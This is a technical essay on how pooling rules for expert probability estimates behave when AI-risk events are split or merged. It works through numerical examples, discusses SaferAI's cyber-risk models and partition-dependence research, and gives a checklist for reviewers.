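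Rescaling these figures gives the logarithmic pool, and the probability of harm rises to 0.09/0.48 = 0.19. It rises because dividing the attack into steps also splits "no harm" into "failed attempt" and "no attempt", and the experts disagree strongly about how to divide the probability between them. The same kind of disagreement causes every shift in the logarithmic pool.

| Method, with equal weights | Attempt | Success given attempt | Harm |
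| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool, node by node | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Linear pool of whole distributions | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Geometric mean of odds, node by node | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic pool of whole distributions | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Geometric means without rescaling | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

An analyst who pools whole distributions linearly can pool the first step by itself but must reweight the experts for the second. With a logarithmic pool of whole distributions, the second step needs no reweighting because the rule is externally Bayesian, but the experts' disagreement about whether an attempt would succeed lowers the pooled probability of an attempt from 0.50 to 0.375. This happens although neither expert was asked anything new about attempts.

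This also limits how well the logarithmic pool preserves independence that experts agree on. Pennock and Wellman show that the pool keeps two events independent if every expert considers them independent, but generally not when both events influence a third. Disagreement about the third event then changes the pooled probabilities of the first two.

Node-by-node averaging can give a different total probability from averaging the experts' totals unless one expert gets all the weight. Suppose Expert 1 has weight w and is certain of both steps, while Expert 2 has weight 1 − w and gives each step a probability of 1/2. Averaging each step and multiplying gives [(1 + w)/2]², while averaging the two totals gives (1 + 3w)/4. These are equal only if w² = w, so w must be 0 or 1.

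A geometric rule can also be safe if the analyst needs only the total. The analyst calculates each expert's probability of harm from that expert's own steps, then takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds of harm. In the example, this gives 0.09, and further splits can't change it because only each expert's overall odds are pooled. However, separately pooled figures for the pathways generally won't add up to that total.

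### Routes that overlap

An attacker may have two routes to a goal, either of which is enough. If both can succeed, we first have to divide the possibilities into mutually exclusive cases: both routes succeed, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does.

Suppose Expert 1 gives the two routes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Expert 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and each treats the routes as independent. Each expert then puts the chance that at least one route succeeds at 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. Averaging the experts' probabilities for each route first gives 0.5 per route, and the chance that at least one succeeds becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

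| | Both succeed | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | At least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Expert 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Linear pool of the cells | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Average each route, then assume independence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Both methods give each route a pooled probability of 0.5, but the overlap is 0.09 under the linear pool and 0.25 under the independence formula. An analyst who saves only the two pooled route probabilities therefore cannot recover the total.

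With ten overlapping routes, the analyst can find the total without listing all 1,024 cells, by calculating each expert's probability that at least one route succeeds and averaging the results. If an expert doesn't think the routes are independent, the analyst needs one more answer from that expert for each pair, such as the chance that both succeed, and possibly more when there are three or more routes.

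Routes can also share a step. Suppose two routes both begin with breaking into a network, which has a probability of 0.5, and each then has an independent 0.5 probability of succeeding. Each complete route has a probability of 0.25, and treating the complete routes as independent gives a probability of 0.44 that at least one succeeds. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, because both routes fail if the break-in fails. Murray and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating shared steps directly.

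When an attacker can use only one route, each expert's total probability of a successful attack depends on which route the attacker chooses and how well it works. Suppose Expert 1 thinks attackers will choose the first route with probability 0.9, and that the first route works with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Expert 2 believes the same with the routes swapped. Each expert's total is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Averaging each input across the experts before calculating the total makes every input 0.5, so the total falls to 0.50. Both experts think attackers will mostly pick the route that works better, but the averaged inputs no longer reflect that belief.

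### Giving specialists more weight in their own field

A linear pool has to use the same weights for every event, even though it seems sensible to trust a biologist more about biological harm and a security researcher more about cyber harm. If the weights vary by field, the pooled total can differ from a total on which all the experts agree.

Suppose the biologist gives biological harm a probability of 0.10 and cyber harm 0.02, and the security researcher gives 0.02 and 0.10. This example treats the two harms as mutually exclusive to keep the arithmetic simple, so both experts put total harm at 0.12. If each specialist gets a weight of 0.8 in their own field and 0.2 in the other, each harm has a pooled probability of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084. The total is 0.168, 40% higher than either expert's. Both experts also gave "no harm" a probability of 0.88, so the three pooled probabilities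 add up to 1.048.

The total rises because each specialist is more worried about their own field, so the larger weights always fall on the larger numbers. If each were less worried about the field they knew best, the same weights would give 0.072. An analyst who defends either figure by arguing that specialists know more is implying that both experts are wrong about the total, and should say so openly.

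Field-specific weights also make the total depend on how events are categorized. Suppose the biologist assigns a probability of 0.03 to a cyberattack that releases a pathogen from a laboratory, and the security researcher assigns it 0.01. The pooled probability is 0.026 if the event is categorized as biological harm and 0.014 if it is categorized as cyber harm.

One compromise is to pool the broad categories using common weights and let each specialist decide the breakdown within their own category. With equal weights, cyber harm has a pooled probability of 0.06. If the security researcher thinks 70% of it would come from ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and 30% from attacks on infrastructure, their probabilities are 0.042 and 0.018. The researcher can keep splitting cyber harm without changing the total. But this is true only for splits and mergers within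 a category. If someone later groups all cyber and biological attacks on hospitals together, the pooled probability for that group can depend on whether they pool before or after regrouping.

### Experts who answer only some questions

A specialist who skips every question outside their field gets zero weight there, so incomplete answers are an extreme case of field-specific weights. If the biologist answers only about biology and the security researcher only about cyber, the pooled probability of harm is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, although each of them believes the total is 0.12. If the researcher answers both questions and the biologist skips cyber, the pooled total is 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16.

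Conditional steps make this much worse. The two experts each put the probability of harm at 0.09. If the analyst asks Expert 1 only about attempts and Expert 2 only about success, the model gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the analyst swaps the questions, it gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Readers couldn't tell from either result that the experts agree on the total, because the analyst never asked them for it.

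Murray and colleagues keep the same experts for a whole model, reasoning that estimating some parameters helps with the others. Each expert also then gives a complete set of answers, which can be propagated through the model. Keeping one panel may be harder for biological weapons, since Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to know both AI and biology than both AI and cybersecurity. When a panel has to be divided, the analyst can still ask everyone for a rough overall total, or show the specialists' answers and reasons to the others, who then fill in the questions they skipped. If gaps remain, no pooling formula can supply the missing beliefs, so it is better to report how much the total changes under different assumptions about them.

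### SaferAI's cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, applies the methodology to nine kinds of cyberattack. The risk-management organisation SaferAI published the report in December 2025. The report estimates annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

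The modellers break the chance of success into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. A tactic is an aim, such as gaining initial access, and an attack fails if any tactic in the model fails. Experts therefore estimate each tactic's chance of success given that the previous one succeeded, and the model multiplies these estimates. The modellers divide some tactics further into techniques. An AND gate joins techniques the attacker must all complete, an OR gate joins alternatives the attacker can all try, and the CHOICE gate again joins routes that rule each other out. The OR formula assumes that the techniques succeed or fail independently.

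As in the methodology paper, each run of the simulation draws every input from one randomly chosen expert. This is equivalent to running each expert's inputs through the model separately and then averaging the results with equal weights. In the earlier examples, this would give 0.09, 0.91 and 0.82. Splitting an event through any of the three gates doesn't change the average, provided that each expert's answers still imply the same total.

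The order of averaging and multiplying matters more for quantities than for probabilities, because the nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers. Suppose one expert expects 100 successful attacks a year costing $10 million each, and another expects 10 costing $1 million each. Their totals are $1 billion and $10 million, which average $505 million. Averaging each input first would give 55 attacks costing $5.5 million each, or about $300 million.

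Following one expert at a time preserves correlations between steps that come from differences among experts, but doesn't by itself preserve those that come from one expert's own uncertainty. Suppose an expert thinks each of two steps has a 0.9 probability of success if defenders adapt slowly and 0.1 if they adapt quickly, and considers the two cases equally likely. The expert's probability that both steps succeed is then 0.41. If the simulation draws each step separately from the expert's stated range, the average is 0.25. Splitting one step into two could therefore lower the total even with a single expert. The models reduce this problem by using estimates that experts make for a given AI benchmark score, which accounts for some of what the steps have in common. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the models omit other correlations, such as a tendency for more attackers to try when attacks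 are more likely to work.

Some of the report's other calculations do pool node by node. To show which factors drive the increase in risk from AI, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method for dividing a total among the factors that produced it. The calculation takes the mean of each factor with and without AI and multiplies the means. Suppose two steps each had a probability of 0.3 without AI, so the probability of harm was 0.09. With AI, one of our two experts gives the steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, so both still put harm at 0.09. The mean for each step rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the method attributes to each step half of an increase from 0.09 to 0.25, even though neither expert believes the risk has increased. The actual panel may disagree less extremely, but these shares may not explain the simulated total.

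Human experts supplied the AI estimates for only one of the nine models, on ransomware attacks against small businesses. For the others, a language model answered in the role of five security experts. The methodology paper describes both taking the arithmetic mean of the five simulated experts' estimates and drawing all inputs from one expert at a time. The two procedures give different totals if experts who give higher estimates for one step also tend to give higher, or lower, estimates for other steps. The simulated experts' estimates varied less than the human experts' did, so the difference may be small, but anyone who reuses the method should record which procedure produced the figure.

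The human experts made two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. For the discussion, the team summarised the first round with medians, which needn't add up across pathways. The final calculation doesn't use these medians, but they might influence it by changing the experts' second-round estimates. In the attack example, the medians for both steps are 0.5. If each expert moves halfway towards them, Expert 1 gives 0.7 and 0.3, Expert 2 gives 0.3 and 0.7, and both totals rise from 0.09 to 0.21. The final pooled total would be 0.21, even though the experts had agreed on 0.09 before the discussion. Showing each expert the totals implied by their own and everyone else's answers would make such a change visible.

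### A network that pools its inputs

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, which UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in January 2026, proposes pooling the experts' answers into a single distribution before propagating it through a Bayesian network. The paper names several established procedures for questioning experts but doesn't prescribe a formula for combining their answers, and it lists how to integrate different data sources among the first things to investigate.

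If the analyst pools each node separately, splitting an event can change its total probability under a linear pool, even when the split is into alternatives. In the earlier example, the experts disagree about which route attackers will choose. With a single node for "the attack succeeds", the linear pool gives 0.82. Adding a node for the choice of route and asking for the chance of success by each lowers the total to 0.50. Splitting the outcomes of the last node doesn't change the total, as long as the weights stay the same, because no later calculation depends on those outcomes. For example, dividing "damage" into narrower bands wouldn't change the pooled chance that some damage occurs.

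The paper also suggests weighting an expert's estimate by the expert's confidence in it, and treating that weight as the number of cases in an imaginary dataset. If confidence varies from node to node, the weights do too, with the same consequences as for the biologist and the security researcher. The imaginary dataset could solve the problem if each weight were the number of attempts that would reach the node according to that expert's own beliefs. In the attack example, weights of 900 and 100 attempts for the second node would give 0.18 for that node and restore the total of 0.09. But an expert's stated confidence doesn't measure that number, and two equally confident experts would bring the total back to 0.25.

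A modeller can keep the network and still pool after propagation by adding one node at the top whose states are the experts, with the chosen weights as their probabilities. Arrows run from this node to every node that the experts estimated, so each expert's answers stay together. With no evidence entered, the probability of harm is 0.09. If the modeller then enters that an attempt has occurred, the experts' weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of success is 0.18. The modeller must store a separate set of tables for each expert, and every expert must have answered every question.

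## Fixing the list of events before pooling

An analyst may have good reasons to keep a logarithmic pool, such as its accuracy on yes/no questions or the way it handles shared evidence. The total then depends on the list of events, so the analyst needs a reason for choosing one list over another and should make that choice before seeing any answers.

### Top-down and bottom-up pooling

Top-down pooling starts with the event whose total probability matters. In the basic example, the analyst pools "harm" against "no harm", gets 0.20, and then divides that figure between the pathways using the experts' conditional shares. Expert 1 gives 0.9 for misuse and 0.1 for loss of control, and Expert 2 gives the reverse. The geometric mean is 0.3 for each pathway, which rescales to 0.5, so each pathway gets half of 0.20, or 0.10.

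Bottom-up pooling starts with the most detailed list and adds up the results. A team that can't choose between the two can report both.

| Procedure | Misuse | Loss of control | Harm | Misuse as a share of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-down | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Bottom-up | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Range over both lists | 0.065–0.10 | 0.065–0.10 | 0.13–0.20 | 50% |

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* notes that geometric pooling commutes with conditionalization, so the shares agree in every case, symmetrical or not. Only the total differs, and the affinity formula gives the difference.

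In that paper's example, two epidemiologists estimate when the next flu pandemic will start. The first gives probabilities of 0.2 for 2019, 0.3 for 2020 and 0.5 for neither year. The second gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The pooled probability of "2019 or 2020" is 0.75 with top-down pooling and 0.743 with bottom-up pooling. In both cases, 2019 accounts for 54% of that probability.

The paper also pools the same answers another way. It treats "2019 or 2020" as a fourth answer alongside the other three and finds the coherent probabilities closest on average to the experts' answers, using a distance measure suited to geometric pooling. This gives 0.728, lower than either of the other figures. The same method gives harm a probability of 0.16 in our basic example. The linear versions of these methods all give the same probabilities, which the paper counts in favour of linear pooling.

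The pathways rank the same whether the analyst works top-down or bottom-up, but the total can change. The choice therefore depends on whether the experts' disagreement about pathways should affect the total. Bottom-up pooling makes sense if each expert has separate evidence against a different pathway, but top-down pooling is easier to defend if they have all read the same reports. Top-down pooling also makes different teams' totals comparable, provided that the teams define harm the same way and pool it against an undivided "no harm".

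### What top-down pooling leaves open

Top-down pooling ensures only that the first event's pooled probability doesn't depend on how the other events are split. If the analyst starts with misuse against everything else, misuse gets a probability of 0.063, and dividing the remainder between loss of control and no harm brings the total probability of harm to 0.128. Someone therefore still has to decide which event comes first.

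The order of the later divisions also matters. Suppose both experts put 0.10 on misuse and 0.10 on loss of control, but one thinks criminals would commit 90% of the misuse and the other thinks states would. The pooled probability of misuse is 0.10 if the analyst first divides harm into misuse and loss of control, but only 0.075 if the analyst divides harm into criminal misuse, state misuse and loss of control in one step.

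The analyst can avoid this by using the geometric mean of odds for the total and a linear pool for the shares. Misuse then gets 0.10 either way, because linear pooling with fixed weights gives the same result however the analyst groups the pathways within harm. This also works when each expert rules out the other's pathway, where the geometric means of the shares would all be zero and couldn't be rescaled to sum to 1.

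Top-down pooling also loses part of the logarithmic pool's advantage with shared evidence. Given the earlier report, which is four times as likely under misuse as under anything else, the probability of harm is 0.38 if the analyst pools top-down before updating and 0.35 if the experts update before the analyst pools.

### Reporting a range

Readers can use a range to see whether the choice of list affects the decision. If the pooled probability varies from 0.13 to 0.20 depending on the list, the choice matters at a threshold of 0.15 but not at 0.40, where the team could stop arguing about it.

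The range depends on which lists the team includes. Adding the earlier list that splits "no harm" into "AI never becomes capable enough" and "safeguards work" extends it to 0.29. Since repeated splitting can push the total almost to zero, the team should name its lists in advance and give a reason for each. The range covers only the effect of the list, but a reader could easily mistake it for the experts' uncertainty about harm.

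Jackson and colleagues argue that, in general, models with different levels of detail can complement each other. Agreement between the models should raise confidence in the estimate, and disagreement can show the analyst which assumptions matter. Two models may also disagree about the amount of damage but agree on which countermeasure helps most, as top-down and bottom-up pooling do when each countermeasure removes a fixed proportion of one pathway. But when the same experts' answers go into every list, agreement between the lists adds no independent evidence.

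They also point to Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it has predicted outcomes. Weather forecasters can do this because they soon learn whether it rained. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. A plain average of 0.13 and 0.20 would still depend on the choice of lists.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may call for an upper-bound estimate, while ranking countermeasures may not. If "no harm" is kept as one event, the highest estimate always comes from leaving harm unsplit too, because splitting harm never raises its total probability under logarithmic pooling. A cautious regulator who wants that highest estimate would therefore use the top-down figure.

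### Which events count as basic

*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) describes a more general way to decide which events to pool first. In its premise-based approach, the analyst chooses some events as basic, called "premises", and pools each one using only the experts' probabilities for that event. The results constrain the probabilities of all other events. For example, a panel might pool "rain" and "heat" first, then calculate the probability of "rain and heat" from the two pooled figures and an estimate of how the events are correlated.

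The second step can require judgement. Suppose misuse and loss of control can both happen, and each has a pooled probability of 0.10. The probability of at least one is 0.20 if they never happen together, 0.19 if they are independent and 0.10 if they always happen together. These assumptions don't determine which figure is right.

The same is true of damage estimates. In the earlier survey, the pooled probabilities were 0.20 for damage above $1 billion and 0.063 for damage above $10 billion. If the analyst assumes that the logarithm of damage follows a bell curve, these two figures imply a probability of 0.013 that damage exceeds $100 billion. No expert gave that number, and assuming a different curve would change it.

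Dietrich and List give three reasons for pooling a premise by itself:

- An expert's belief about the premise may shape their other beliefs without being shaped by them, so the other beliefs add nothing relevant.
- A group may want to reason as a single agent would, from premises to conclusions.
- The analyst may simply define a premise as an event whose pooled probability should depend only on the experts' probabilities for it.

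The first reason depends on how the experts reached their numbers. An expert who starts from an overall view of how often new technologies cause disasters, then divides that figure among the pathways, treats harm as basic. Another may treat the pathways as basic, estimating misuse and loss of control separately and adding them up. The analyst can ask each expert which number came first, but their answers may differ.

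The second reason could suit a public body that has to explain its conclusion step by step. The third fits a regulator whose threshold applies to total harm, but as Dietrich and List admit, this reason gives no guidance on which events to choose. They also consider a test based on language, where an event is basic if we can state it without words such as "or" and "and". The result of this test depends on the modeller's wording, because "AI causes harm" passes and "misuse or loss of control causes harm" fails, even if both sentences describe the same event.

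If the pathways are basic, the experts' agreement on 0.20 gives less support for that figure. Dietrich and List point out that agreement on a non-basic event may be spurious when people disagree about its basis. They are discussing events that everyone considers certain, but the same doubt applies to two experts who reach 0.20 for opposite reasons.

Bottom-up logarithmic pooling is still not a premise-based method, because rescaling makes the pooled probability of misuse depend on the experts' answers about other events. As in the classic theorem, the pool must be linear if misuse, loss of control and no harm are all premises, but it can be the geometric mean of odds if the only premise is whether harm occurs. An analyst who wants a method that is both premise-based and geometric would therefore pool the total probability of harm first.

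### Experts who divide harm differently

So far, the experts have all used the same list of events. Bordley (2009), in *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*, argues that forcing a common list on experts can make their answers less informative, because they often think about a problem in different ways. His method lets each expert use a different partition. A client starts with their own beliefs about an event and updates them on the probabilities that the experts report. Different partitions are easier to handle this way than in a logarithmic pool, which needs every expert's probability for every event on one list.

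Suppose two experts both give harm a probability of 0.20. The first divides it by cause, with 0.18 for misuse and 0.02 for loss of control. The second divides it by target, with 0.15 for infrastructure and 0.05 for everything else. A common list that keeps both divisions has four kinds of harm, such as "misuse against infrastructure", and neither expert has given a probability for any of them.

An analyst who pools bottom-up has to assume how each expert would divide harm on the question they weren't asked. If the analyst assumes an even division, the logarithmic pool gives harm a probability of 0.18. If the analyst assumes that each expert would accept the other's division, the experts' probabilities all match and the pool gives 0.20. Top-down pooling avoids these assumptions for the total, but a combined breakdown by cause and target still needs them.

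*Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* offers an alternative for analysts willing to give up the logarithmic pool. It generalizes linear averaging so that experts can choose which events to assess and don't have to give coherent answers. In tests on real forecasting data, the method's gains in accuracy were competitive with those of rival methods. However, splitting an event can still change its total probability, because different experts may answer for different parts of it.

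### How much detail to ask for

Someone has to decide how finely to divide the model, whatever the pooling rule. Murray and colleagues favour fairly detailed estimates of an attack's chance of success. Detail makes questions easier to answer, and it can reveal unexpected interactions between steps and show where further research would reduce uncertainty most. But when experts picture different mechanisms for the narrow steps, their combined estimates may not describe any coherent scenario. Detail also takes time, and one model can require up to a month of part-time work from each expert.

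Their rules for deciding when to split a step are roughly these:

- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model covers all the ways AI could affect it.
- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path.
- Leave out steps that the attack doesn't need.
- Leave out steps that would fail for the same reason as an earlier one, since the model would count that failure twice.
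- Stop when choosing the parts would introduce more error than letting experts consider every route at once. This is common when there are data on whether a step succeeds but not on how.

These rules are sensible ways to get good estimates, but they don't stop splits or merges from changing a logarithmically pooled total. Under the first rule, a modeller has a reason to split "misuse" if the panel finds it hard to estimate, and the split can lower the pooled probability of harm. The third rule does prevent some needless shifts. Suppose a modeller splits harm by whether the attacker publicly claims responsibility, and two experts divide it 80:20 and 20:80. The pooled probability falls from 0.20 to 0.167, although the claim has no bearing on whether the harm occurs. With top-down pooling, the team can apply all five rules to the pathways without changing the total.

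A critic of SaferAI's models publicly questioned whether their detail makes the total more accurate. He suspected that security experts would give better estimates if the team described an AI system to them and asked directly for the annual damage. Experts who answer directly can allow for effects that a fixed model omits, such as more attackers appearing when attacks become profitable, or defenders spending more as losses grow.

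SaferAI's researchers replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier, and that groups reached consensus on them more readily. They also cited a textbook that supports detailed questions with three studies from 1988 to 1996. But they conceded that the gain might be lost when the model combines the answers, and that those studies might not apply to their kind of model. They also couldn't learn from a single total where the risk comes from, which is one of the main things they want to know.

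The critic was right that easy consensus is not evidence of accuracy. If experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model that connects the questions to the total, and the organisers chose that model. The researchers answered that experts may disagree about a total because they imagine different scenarios, and that narrow questions help to distinguish this from real disagreement about the risk. That is a good reason to define the scenario carefully, but a team could define it carefully and still ask for a total.

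Neither side had a direct comparison of the two approaches for AI risk. SaferAI's researchers said they would like to use both and check the detailed model against the direct answers, but hadn't had the time or money. Asking for both would also give an analyst what top-down pooling needs, a total from each expert and a way to divide it. (Experts may give a different total after thinking through the details, so the analyst should keep both answers.)

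The 2026 workshop report by Jackson and colleagues is more cautious about adding detail than SaferAI's methodology. It warns that a complex model built on sparse data can give a false sense of accuracy and make the results extremely sensitive to poorly supported assumptions. Each new parameter may also be correlated with all the others. Five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45, but most current models assume the parameters are independent.

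The report calls for research on when extra complexity makes a model less reliable, but doesn't set a stopping rule. It suggests that thresholds fixed in advance will probably need simpler, more repeatable models than exploratory work does. This favours using a short list of events to estimate the total risk, and keeping the detail for deciding how to respond.

### What to write down before elicitation

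The analyst should write down the list of events before anyone gives a probability, because someone who has seen the probabilities can tell which split would lower the total.

The plan should begin by defining the event that the decision depends on. "Harm from AI" is too vague, because the definition needs a type and amount of damage, a time period and a rule for attributing the damage to AI. If a regulator will compare the result with a threshold, the event should match the one the threshold applies to.

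The plan should next list all the events, including any division of "no harm". The events must be mutually exclusive, so the plan has to specify where to count a case that involves both misuse and loss of control. It should also give the reason for each division. Workshop participants wanted modellers to track the assumptions and evidence behind each parameter, and the same record could cover the list of events.

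The plan must then state the level at which to pool, the pooling rule, and the weights. For the basic example, it might say: "Take the equally weighted geometric mean of the odds of harm, then split the resulting probability according to the equally weighted average of the experts' conditional shares." In a model with successive steps, the plan should add that the analyst calculates each expert's total from that expert's own answers before pooling.

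Last, the plan needs a rule for splitting events later. The simplest rule is to divide the event's existing pooled probability among its parts. This also works when the total is calculated bottom-up. Suppose the team has pooled misuse, loss of control and no harm, and later separates misuse by criminals from misuse by states. Under the rule, the two groups share the existing 0.065, and the probability of harm stays at 0.13. If the team instead pooled the longer list afresh, and the experts split misuse 90:10 and 10:90 between the two groups, the probability of harm would fall to 0.107.

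The rule shouldn't apply when someone points out a way for AI to cause harm that none of the experts had included in the original 0.20. The experts may then have reason to raise their totals, and the analyst should ask all of them again.

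## Finding out why a pooled figure changed

Suppose a team splits harm into pathways, questions its experts again and gets a different pooled probability. Part of the change, called the pooling shift, may come from the pooling rule, because disagreement about the pathways affects the result of a logarithmic pool. The rest, called the elicitation shift, may come from the experts, whose probabilities for the pathways may not add up to the totals they gave before. A reviewer who has each expert's answers can measure both shifts.

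### How the list of events changes people's answers

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how people judge a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. The version for experienced mechanics had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". One group imagined 100 cases of a car that won't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that left out three branches.

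The cases from the missing branches should all have moved to "all other problems". If the first group put 40 cases on those three branches, for example, the second group's figure for "all other problems" should have been about 40 higher. The mechanics moved too few cases, and so did college students. People also gave a branch more importance when the tree showed it as two branches, and a modeller who splits harm makes a similar change.

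Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers an explanation. In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death due to an accident" and "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" describe the same event, but the longer description usually gets a higher probability. Each description has some amount of support, s, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

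s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Listing the parts of an event can raise its support, and judging the parts separately can raise the total probability further. Suppose "harm" has support 2 and "no harm" has support 8, so an expert gives harm a probability of 2/10 = 0.20. If the wording "misuse or loss of control" raises the support for harm to 2.5, the probability becomes 2.5/10.5 = 0.24. If the expert judges each pathway separately, with support of 1.5 against 8, each gets 1.5/9.5 = 0.16 and the sum is 0.32. If a detailed description of "no harm" instead raises its support from 8 to 10, the probability of harm falls to 2/12 = 0.17.

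Splitting harm into more events tends to raise the experts' own totals for harm, but if their beliefs are held fixed, it can only lower the figure a logarithmic pool gives. Splitting "no harm" reverses both effects. With a logarithmic pool, the change in the experts' answers and the change due to pooling therefore tend to cancel at least partly.

The list can also affect answers in another way. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found in five studies that people's probabilities drift towards an equal share for every event on the list. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a similar model, in which a judgement is a weighted mixture of the support for an event and an equal-shares prior. In its simplest form, with m events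 on the list,

stated probability = (1 − λ) × belief + λ/m,

where λ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. If an expert believes that harm has a probability of 0.20 and λ is 0.1, the expert says 0.23 on the list "harm, no harm". After a split into two pathways, the expert's answers add up to 0.247. An analyst gets the same two figures by mixing a uniform distribution into a linear pool, as in the earlier example of pooling without zero preservation, but here the experts do the mixing themselves.

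Even the wording of a question can suggest a list of possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day next week?" suggests two possibilities and a starting point of 1/2, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day, and a starting point of 1/7.

The cause affects which answer deserves more trust. The detailed answers may be better if the list reminds experts of real dangers they had forgotten, but worse if experts are spreading probability evenly over whatever the modeller listed. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether the car results arose because people overlook causes they can't easily bring to mind, find the categories ambiguous, or trust the tree to be reasonably complete. Fox and Clemen conclude that easier recall, ambiguous categories and guesses about what the questioner wants cannot fully explain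 the tendency towards equal shares. A reviewer therefore can't assume that either the direct or the detailed answer is the expert's "real" one.

Expertise reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Fox and Clemen found less bias among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were also susceptible. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, more knowledgeable people made smaller errors with incomplete fault trees but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

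Researchers have also found that listing the ways an outcome could happen raises its judged probability in medicine, financial auditing, product failures and court cases. But when the listed examples are unlikely, people sometimes give the detailed description a lower probability than the general one.

We can't tell from these experiments how large the shift would be for a panel on AI risk. Murray and colleagues compared human and language-model estimators on a cyberattack model. The language model's probabilities were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities were often lower. Both groups worked with the same steps, so the comparison doesn't show how either would respond to a split. An analyst could test this on a language model by asking for the total probability in one conversation and the probability of each pathway in another, so that neither answer affects the other.

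### Why a linear pool moves too

A linear pool keeps its total after a split only if each expert's own answers add up. Write Tᵢ for the total that expert i gives directly and Sᵢ for the sum of the same expert's pathway probabilities. With fixed weights, the linear pool changes by

w₁(S₁ − T₁) + w₂(S₂ − T₂) + … + wₙ(Sₙ − Tₙ).

This is the weighted average of the experts' own shifts. A larger panel doesn't remove it if most experts shift in the same direction. If one expert's total rises by 0.05 and another's falls by 0.05, an equally weighted pool stays the same even though both experts are inconsistent. A reviewer should therefore look at each expert's shift as well as the average.

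### The check, step by step

The check needs three pooled figures, A, B and C:

1. Obtain each expert's direct probability of harm and each expert's probabilities for the pathways.
2. Add up the pathway probabilities within each expert.
3. Pool the direct totals on the list "harm, no harm". Call the result A. It should match the original published figure.
4. Pool the sums from step 2 on the same two-entry list. Call the result B. The elicitation shift is B − A.
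5. Pool the pathway probabilities on the detailed list and add up the pooled pathways. Call the result C. The pooling shift is C − B.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a linear pool and unchanged weights. B and C should now be equal.
7. Check whether the panel, the weights or the definitions of the events changed between the two published figures.

If B and C differ under the linear pool, the likely causes are an arithmetic mistake, a missing answer or weights that vary between events. In step 2, if the model has conditional steps, the reviewer runs each expert's inputs through the model instead of adding probabilities. If the analyst pooled node by node, the reviewer should also compare that result with C, because averaging each node separately can change the total by itself.

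Independent answers at both levels are hard to get because an expert's answer at one level can influence their answer at the other. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model a stated probability as a mixture of the expert's belief, a bias from the list of events and a bias from the expert's earlier answers. Suppose an expert has just answered 0.20 for harm and would otherwise give pathway probabilities that sum to 0.28. If the earlier answer has a weight of 0.3, the sum becomes 0.7 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.256, and the measured shift is 0.056 instead of 0.08. Leaving time between the questions and varying their order across experts would help.

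Experts may also learn something between the rounds, so the reviewer should ask the original question again in the second round. Suppose an expert's direct answer has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, and their probabilities for the pathways sum to 0.28. The rise of 0.05 may reflect new information, and the remaining 0.03 may come from asking the more detailed question.

A change of panel can look like the effect of a split. Suppose two experts each give 0.20, and a third, who gives 0.50, joins before the second round. The equally weighted linear pool rises from 0.20 to 0.30 even though no event was split. To remove this effect, the reviewer can first compare pooled figures using only the experts who answered in both rounds.

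The definition of harm may also have changed, for example from damage by 2030 to damage by 2035. If misuse and loss of control can overlap, the reviewer has to subtract each expert's probability that both happen from the sum in step 2.

### Two shifts that nearly cancel

Suppose two equally weighted experts each give a probability of 0.20 when asked directly about harm. When asked about misuse and loss of control separately, Expert 1 gives 0.24 for misuse and 0.04 for loss of control, and Expert 2 gives 0.04 and 0.24. Each expert's two figures add up to 0.28, so we take the probability of no harm as 0.72.

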